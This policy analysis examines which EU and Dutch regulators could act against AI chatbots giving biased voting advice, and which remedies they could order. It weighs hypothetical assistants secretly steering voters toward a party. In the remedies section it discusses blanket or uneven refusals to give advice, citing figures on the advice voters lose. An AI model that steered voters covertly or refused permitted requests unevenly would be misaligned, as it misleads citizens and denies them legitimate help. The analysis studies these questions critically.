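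If ChatGPT recommends GroenLinks-PvdA to a voter because its model tends to name well-known parties, hardly any of these rules apply. The party did not request or pay for the recommendation, and OpenAI did not design it to win the party votes. The skew in the Dutch authority's test of October 2025 was therefore not political advertising, however large its effect.

The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act treat personalised voting advice as intended to influence voters. Despite the similar wording, this does not necessarily make the advice "designed to influence" them under the advertising regulation, because the two laws address different things. The AI Act regulates systems, and a system can influence voters even if it recommends a different party to each of them. The advertising regulation covers messages and requires the public to know who is behind them, but a neutral voting aid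 has no sponsor for a label to name.

Political advertising does not always involve payment, because in-house activities also count. A party that put a chatbot on its own website to persuade visitors to vote for it would probably be publishing political advertising. The same could apply to a company that instructed its assistant to favour one party. An authority would need evidence of the instruction, because accidental bias could produce the same answers.

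### If a party paid for a place in the answer

Once a party pays a chatbot company to show its message, the company must label the message as a political advertisement, name the sponsor and link to a notice with details such as the amount paid and the election concerned. In the three months before a vote, the company may not sell such advertising to sponsors from outside the EU, with narrow exceptions.

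Under the political advertising rules, a company may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if it collected the data directly from the person and she explicitly consented to their use for political advertising. It may not profile people using special categories of data, such as political opinions, even with their consent.

Suppose the liberal party VVD wanted to advertise in a chatbot. It could pay for a labelled message shown to every Dutch user, because this requires no profiling. Showing the message only below answers about taxes would be less clearly legal, because the topic comes from what a particular user has just written, though advertisers usually regard matching an advertisement to a topic as harmless. Showing it only to users who say they want lower taxes would very probably breach the ban, since the company would be selecting people by their political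 opinions.

A party might instead pay for the assistant to name it first. The recommendation would then be an advertisement, and the company would have to label it. A label would not be enough if the assistant had also used the voter's views to decide whether to recommend the party, so a company could hardly sell places in personalised voting advice without breaking the law.

A party that pays to show every user an accurate sentence from its manifesto therefore has to meet detailed requirements, none of which apply to an assistant that misstates the same manifesto without being paid. This makes sense for a law about money and hidden sponsors, but it means that the regulation cannot serve as a general standard for voting advice. An assistant's provider could also avoid the issue altogether by refusing political advertisements, as Google and Meta did in the EU when the regulation began to apply.

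### The Dutch division of supervision

The regulation gives data protection authorities the rules on targeting and lets each country distribute the rest. The Dutch government chose a system with four authorities, which the data protection authority describes in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Uitvoerings- en handhavingstoets concept-Uitvoeringswet Verordening (EU) 2024/900* (2025):

| Authority | Planned task |
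|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Use of personal data to target political advertisements, and openness about it |
| Commissariaat voor de Media (media authority) | Labels and transparency notices; national contact point |
| ACM | Online intermediaries that carry political advertisements |
| Dutch Authority for Political Parties, still to be created | Political parties |

A paid recommendation in ChatGPT could involve all four authorities. The media authority would check the label, the data protection authority would check how the voter's opinions were used, the ACM would check the service that carried the advertisement, and the new authority would check the party that paid for it. The data protection authority warned that they would have to coordinate to avoid interfering with one another's work. It planned to meet and exchange information regularly with the other three.

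It also expected few complaints, because voters generally do not notice when someone influences them unlawfully, so it wanted to monitor advertisements itself before and during elections. It planned to keep most investigations small enough to finish quickly. It could prohibit a company from processing data, or order the company to stop a breach and impose a penalty if the company did not comply. It asked for about €1.3 million a year for this work. Its reasoning applies equally to voting advice, but the money was for supervising advertisements.

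The system was incomplete when the Dutch voted in the municipal elections of March 2026. The data protection authority already had its powers over targeting, because the regulation itself appoints it. The media authority was only the intended supervisor of the transparency rules, because the government had not yet submitted the implementing law to parliament. Two weeks before the vote, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations wrote that the media authority would point out the rules to anyone who seemed to be breaking them. It had also published a decision tree to help parties and companies decide whether a message was political advertising.

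The Dutch data protection authority would again need help from abroad with large assistants. In its 2025 assessment, it expected the GDPR's division of competence to matter when large platforms use personal data for political advertisements. If ChatGPT targeted Dutch voters with a party's message, the Irish authority would therefore normally lead the investigation into the targeting, even if the party and the election were also Dutch.

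## Which authority should lead: the options compared

Eight days before a Dutch election, a voter describes her views to ChatGPT. They match the CDA's on nearly every subject, but ChatGPT recommends voting for the PVV. That evening she fills in StemWijzer, which ranks the CDA first, and she decides to complain.

The ACM would forward the voter's complaint to Ireland. The Dutch data protection authority could take it up only if OpenAI had misused her data, and even then its Irish counterpart would normally lead. The Kiesraad could confirm that both parties are standing, but she already knows that. The Commission would not open a case about one answer, and rightly so, since even a good questionnaire sometimes matches a voter with the wrong party.

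Suppose a researcher repeats the question with 200 similar profiles and ChatGPT recommends the PVV for 150 of them. The table shows, for each of three dates, what each authority could do with this evidence if an election were eight days away.

| Authority | October 2025 | December 2026 | After December 2027 | Speed and strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities (GDPR; AI Act) | Can warn voters; can act against misuse of political opinions, usually through Ireland | The same | The Dutch authority can also ask the AI Office to act, if the Dutch law is in force | A warning within a day; an urgent order within days or weeks, but only about data |
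| Kiesraad (electoral law) | No power over the advice | The same | The same | Can publish facts the same day; no order |
| ACM and Irish media regulator (Digital Services Act) | No rule against a bad recommendation | Can send evidence to the Commission | The same, and the evidence can support a case | A few days to pass on evidence; no order about election risks |
| Commission (Digital Services Act) | No election duties for ChatGPT | ChatGPT is designated, but its duties start at the turn of the year | Can examine whether OpenAI assessed and reduced the risk | Interim measures in urgent cases; otherwise about two years; fines of up to 6% of turnover |
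| Commission and AI Office (AI Act) | Duties for new models, but no power to enforce them | Can demand documents and test the model, but skewed advice is probably not a systemic risk under this Act | Can also enforce the high-risk rules, if they cover ChatGPT | Up to four months to answer a national request; can require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover |

The voter could not count on a correction before election day at any of these dates. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's instructions within hours, so an informal request to the company would probably still be the quickest remedy.

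The next Dutch vote, for the provinces and water boards on 17 March 2027, falls between the last two dates. By then OpenAI must have assessed ChatGPT's risks to elections, but the high-risk rules will not yet apply. If the researcher wrote to the Commission on 9 March, the Commission could ask OpenAI that week whether it had tested Dutch voting advice. If OpenAI had never tested it, the Commission could fairly easily show a probable breach of the duty to assess risks. If OpenAI had tested it and taken some measures, the Commission would have to show that those measures were inadequate, and it could hardly do that in eight days.

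The four existing candidates for the leading role have very different strengths:

| Candidate | Power over a large assistant's advice | Independence from government | Knowledge of elections | Technical capacity | Speed | Reach over foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Only over personal data | Strong | Limited | Growing | Quick warnings, slow cross-border cases | Mostly through the lead authority |
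| Electoral authority | None in the Netherlands, some in Ireland | Differs by country | Strong | Limited | Quick on facts | Weak |
| National platform regulator | Little | Strong | Limited | Moderate | Quick contacts, few orders | Strong only in the company's home country |
| Commission with its AI Office | Strongest | Weak | Limited | Best access, limited staff | Slow | Strong |

### A data protection authority

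The European Data Protection Board argued in July 2024 that member states should have data protection authorities supervise high-risk AI in sensitive areas, including elections. The German data protection authorities want the same, and the Dutch government has chosen this solution. Data protection authorities are used to working independently of ministers, and they already handle complaints about the misuse of data on people's political opinions.

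The plan of the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat would also make the Dutch authority responsible for the ban on manipulative AI and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, except at financial institutions. If a voting aid like keus.nl secretly steered its users towards one party, the authority could therefore examine the manipulation, the use of personal data and the quality requirements together. It also has relevant experience, having tested assistants before two elections.

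Members of parliament doubt that the authority has enough staff. In *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, a list of questions from the Dutch parliament's digital affairs committee, the CDA party asks how the government will ensure that the authority can cope with so many tasks. Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol* calls AI supervision a significant extension of the authority's work. When the government presented its plan, it had not yet decided whether to provide extra money or have regulators drop other work.

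Testing alone should not cost much. With 15 parties, 200 profiles per party and five assistants, the authority would need 15,000 conversations, most of which a program could conduct. The authority would need far more staff to investigate a company, answer its lawyers and defend a fine in court.

A more awkward problem is that the authority has called on providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. If the authority led supervision, it would also have to judge how good such advice must be, and a company that wanted to improve its advice might doubt it would get a fair hearing. The authority could answer that it also wants systems giving voting advice to meet the high-risk requirements, which would be pointless if it thought no such system could be acceptable. It should still publish its standard before testing any company against it.

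Even with more staff, it could not use the AI Act against ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over them. But the amendment responsible, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits that competence to "the obligations under this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, so data protection authorities keep their GDPR powers over the same products. If OpenAI stored the voter's political opinions without permission, the Irish authority could order it to stop, regardless of the AI Office's view of the recommendation.

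### An electoral authority

An electoral authority would be the natural choice if chatbots only got dates and candidates wrong. The Irish Electoral Commission comes closest to having the necessary powers, at least on paper. The Dutch Kiesraad has none, and it still does not seem to want them. *Reactie op adviezen aan BZK over de gemeenteraadsverkiezing op 18 maart 2026* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) lists the five recommendations the Kiesraad made after the March 2026 municipal elections. They cover matters such as repeat elections, voter registration and proxy votes, and none mentions AI voting aids, although keus.nl had closed only weeks before the vote.

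The Kiesraad has some technical skill. In March, 14 municipalities used Abacus, its new software for calculating results, without serious problems. But the association of municipal civil affairs officers warned that the personal support those 14 received would be impossible in a national rollout. Because the Kiesraad has to train every Dutch municipality to use the software, it is unlikely to have time for 15,000 conversations with chatbots.

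Its knowledge would be most useful to whichever authority runs the tests. The candidate lists for the March vote became final only on 16 February, 30 days beforehand, because parties could appeal to the Council of State. An authority unaware of this might test chatbots in January and count it as an error if they left out a party whose place on the ballot nobody could yet confirm.

### The national platform regulator

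The ACM does not claim the lead role. In a written statement to the Dutch Senate, it said that only the Commission has the power to ensure that very large platforms deal with systemic risks (ACM, 2025). It offered to receive reports, pass them on and coordinate the Dutch authorities.

The ACM can also already intervene when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers, according to the government's AI plan, though discussions of voting advice tend to overlook this power. If a company advertised its assistant as a neutral election adviser while knowing that it hardly ever recommended the CDA, the ACM might treat the claim as misleading advertising. The ACM would not have to decide which party suits a voter, because the case would be about the company's promise. It would have little basis for a case if the company made no such promise.

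Germany plans to have the Bundesnetzagentur enforce both the Digital Services Act and most of the AI Act, which would let one organisation compare what a company says about election risks under each law. This would help less with ChatGPT, because the Commission enforces the most important duties under both laws.

Dutch authorities also have difficulty overseeing foreign companies. The interior minister writes that Dutch options are limited even under the political advertising rules, where Ireland is often responsible. Before the March elections, his ministry visited the Irish regulator and several large platforms, and the Dutch media authority shares its findings with Ireland. These contacts are useful, but the Dutch still depend on the Irish regulator's priorities.

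There could be an argument for Ireland to lead for the whole EU, since OpenAI, Google and Meta are all there. But the Irish media regulator would need to understand elections in 27 countries, and the law would still leave the Commission to enforce the duties on election risks.

### The Commission with its AI Office

Only the Commission can require OpenAI to reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections across the EU. The Dutch interior minister has accepted this in practice. According to Bikker and Heerma, he raises AI voting aids in his talks with the Commission because the providers operate internationally.

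PRO, the successor of GroenLinks-PvdA, is concerned about whether the Commission is independent enough. In the committee's questions, PRO's members point out that AI regulation is part of the negotiations between the Commission and the United States. They ask whether this makes supervision of the largest models vulnerable to lobbying and political pressure.

A small national authority would not necessarily resist political pressure better than the Commission, and its decision would achieve less if it applied in only one country. The Commission has to give reasons for a fine, and the company can challenge it in court. A decision not to open a case is much harder to challenge, so political pressure could do the most damage at that stage. Independent authorities can reduce this risk by testing assistants themselves and publishing the results, because the Commission would then have to explain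 publicly why it did nothing.

The Commission can act against ChatGPT under two laws, and from January 2027 the Digital Services Act will be the better basis for a case about skewed advice. Its Article 34 mentions elections, and the Commission will not have to prove that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to influence votes or that the errors come from unusually advanced capabilities.

The AI Act will matter more for assistants that are too small for designation. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office has enforced the bans and transparency duties for products such as Le Chat since August 2026. If Le Chat gave the voter the same bad advice in March 2027, neither the bans nor the transparency duties would help her, and the AI Office would have to wait for the high-risk duties to take effect. The Commission is therefore a good lead authority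 for ChatGPT but, for now, a weak one for Le Chat.

### A shared arrangement with a named lead

The Dutch authorities already cooperate on digital matters. The ACM mentions a chamber for the Digital Services Act with 12 participating organisations, and the interior ministry has an "election table" where it discusses signs of foreign interference. In his July letter, the minister argued that extra measures against interference work best within the existing election organisation (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties). None of these arrangements determines who would have to act if ChatGPT gave the CDA's supporters bad voting advice.

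JA21 asked the government which regulator takes the lead when powers overlap. The VVD worried that ten market surveillance authorities would be inefficient and interpret the law differently, and D66 suggested that the coordinating regulators might draw up joint enforcement frameworks. All three parties were discussing the AI Act as a whole, but voting advice is one of the areas where a clear answer to JA21's question would help most, because without one each authority can correctly say that another has the relevant power.

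Under present law, the best arrangement would be for the Commission to lead on designated assistants and a single national authority to lead on everything that happens within a country. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority is the obvious choice for the national role. It would receive complaints about voting advice, run the tests before each election and, once the Dutch law is in force, supervise small sites such as keus.nl. The Kiesraad would supply dates and candidate lists. The ACM would send evidence about designated services to the Commission through its existing channel.

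The media authority should take part too. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that, shortly before ChatGPT's designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in it across Europe. If OpenAI allowed political advertisements, voters might see paid messages next to unpaid advice, and the authorities would have to determine which content was paid for.

For the vote on 17 March 2027, the data protection authority could start testing in January, using the parties' programmes. By early February it could send the results to the companies and the Commission and ask for a response within two weeks. The candidate lists would be final in mid-February if appeals took as long as in 2026. The authority could then repeat the test and publish the results by the end of the month. Voters would have more than two weeks to consider them, compared with eight days in October 2025.

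A named lead would have to give reasons whenever it declined to act, and during a campaign it would have to give them within days. Without that duty, the arrangement would only add another meeting. The data protection authority could not force the Commission to meet such a deadline, but the two could agree on it in advance. The Commission would lose little by agreeing, because it would be promising only to answer, not to reach a particular result.

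The drawback of having two lead authorities is that someone must decide which one is responsible, for example when a small voting aid runs inside ChatGPT. In that case the Commission should lead, because OpenAI controls the service and the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over systems that are part of a very large search engine. A single EU agency independent of the Commission would be simpler, but lawmakers would have to create it first, which could take years.

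### The duty to cooperate

Authorities that share a case must take one another into account. The leading judgment is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, which the EU's Court of Justice issued on 4 July 2023. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had barred Facebook from combining users' data from different websites and apps without their consent. It based its decision partly on the GDPR. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken that law.

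The Court held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR when its own case requires this, but only in cooperation with the data protection authorities:

- If the competent data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, the competition authority may not contradict that ruling. It can still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
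- If the competition authority is in doubt, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and, where appropriate, wait for its decision.
- The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. If it does not reply, or has no objection, the competition authority can continue.

The judgment rests on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, so its reasoning probably extends beyond competition law. Suppose the Commission investigates whether ChatGPT uses political opinions from old conversations to steer voters. The Irish data protection authority would decide whether OpenAI may use those opinions at all. The Commission should ask for the authority's view and respect any existing decision, but a slow reply should not block the whole investigation.

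However, the judgment does not create new powers. The Bundeskartellamt could act because it had a competition case of its own. The Kiesraad has no power over voting advice, and consulting the Commission would not give it any.

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Board adopted draft guidelines on how the GDPR and the Digital Services Act fit together. Under the draft, both laws apply side by side, and the authorities should consult each other when a case under one law raises questions about the other. For instance, an assessment of ChatGPT's election risks would have to cover the use of political opinions, and the Commission should not interpret "profiling" differently from the data protection authorities.

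The Board and the Commission also began work on joint guidelines for the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act requires member states to facilitate coordination between its market surveillance authorities and other relevant regulators. A recital in the July 2026 amendment adds that supervision should not create overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement. None of these texts names a lead authority for voting advice or sets a deadline suited to an election campaign.

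The data protection authorities' joint taskforce on ChatGPT is a precedent for closer cooperation. According to a Tweede Kamer document, it included the Dutch authority. A similar group for elections could agree on one test method, so that OpenAI would not face 27 different ones. The group would need members from outside data protection, because the taskforce dealt with personal data and not with how ChatGPT treats political parties.

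### What a lead authority could order

Having chatbots refuse to give voting advice is the simplest remedy to describe. The Dutch data protection authority wants this, and OpenAI has tried it in the United States. Officials would not have to judge which party the chatbot should have named.

But by Atkinson and Saproza's figures for Gemini, refusal would protect roughly one voter in eight from worse advice and deny better advice to about four times as many. Those figures cover only three issues, but an authority that orders refusal should still have to show that the harm it prevents is greater than this loss. Some voters would also switch to a less careful assistant or a site like keus.nl.

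Uneven refusals create another problem. The interior minister doubts that platforms meet their obligations under the Digital Services Act if they ban political advertisements but enforce the ban unequally across parties. Lawmakers wrote some of those obligations for users' posts, so they do not fully fit an assistant's answers. The concern about unequal treatment still applies, because an assistant that refuses to recommend small parties but sometimes names the PVV may be more harmful than one that answers everyone.

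Voters lose less if the chatbot refers them to an established voting aid. ChatGPT could answer the question and add a link to StemWijzer, or give only the link. An authority could check this in minutes, and OpenAI could introduce it within a day. However, a referral is of little use where no questionnaire exists, as in some Dutch municipalities, and many people ask a chatbot because they do not want to respond to 30 statements. Requiring a link to StemWijzer but not to Kieskompas would also favour one maker over another, so an authority should accept any voting aid that publishes its method and treats all parties equally.

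Source requirements would prevent many factual errors. An assistant would have to use the official candidate list and each party's current programme, and show which passage supports a claim. Peters and colleagues' results suggest that this would work fairly well. When they hid the right passage among four irrelevant ones, average scores stayed within one percentage point of those for the passage alone, but when they removed it, scores fell from 97% to 86%. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Digital Services Act allows regulators to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. But even when given the right programme, an assistant can rank the CDA too low.

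Only an audit with separate results for each party's supporters would reveal differences in the advice they receive. Peters and colleagues point out that no standardised audit exists, so developers and regulators have no clear procedure to follow. The authority should publish its method in advance but keep some of the test profiles secret, so that companies cannot train their models on the answers.

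Such an audit can use invented voters. If a company also wanted to check real conversations, the July 2026 amendment might help. It allows providers of all AI systems and models to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. A company could argue that advice that systematically leaves out a party affects the right to vote, but a data protection authority might disagree.

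### A public authority as judge of political answers

Hugo de Jonge's warning about a "Ministry of Truth" applies to some extent to all of these remedies. EU law protects the right to receive information as well as the right to spread it. An authority's order to stop ChatGPT from recommending a party would interfere with what voters may read, even though no human wrote the recommendation.

The risk of political abuse is a good reason to keep ministers out of individual cases, but it does not rule out supervision. An authority can compare how an assistant treats supporters of different parties without judging whose policies are better. It would still have to make debatable choices, such as which issues to include and how large a difference to tolerate. It should publish those choices before the campaign and apply them to every party in parliament.

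A German case shows that courts can deal quickly with complaints about unequal treatment. Six days before the European elections of 2019, an administrative court in Cologne stopped the Wahl-O-Mat because users could compare their answers with no more than eight parties at a time. Volt, a small party, had complained that this put lesser-known parties at a disadvantage, and the court could rule on that without judging Volt's politics. The federal agency behind the questionnaire settled with Volt within days, and the Wahl-O-Mat went back online before the vote.

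The precedent has limits because the agency is a public body that must give parties equal opportunities, whereas OpenAI is a private company without the same constitutional duty. A newspaper may recommend a party, and a company could claim the same freedom for its assistant. That claim would be fairly convincing if the company told users that its assistant favoured a party, but it is much weaker when the company presents the assistant as neutral and neither the company nor the voter has chosen the bias.

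An authority should therefore begin by publishing audit results and issue orders only for clearer failures. If an audit shows that ChatGPT correctly identifies 95% of PVV supporters but only 5% of CDA supporters, the authority should publish both figures and ask OpenAI to correct the problem. The Commission could require a change if OpenAI had ignored the risk. A temporary refusal to recommend parties would be justified if OpenAI could not correct the fault before the vote, provided that the refusal covered every party and ChatGPT still answered factual questions. ChatGPT could then tell the voter in the example what the CDA and the PVV propose on the subjects she cares about, with links to both programmes.
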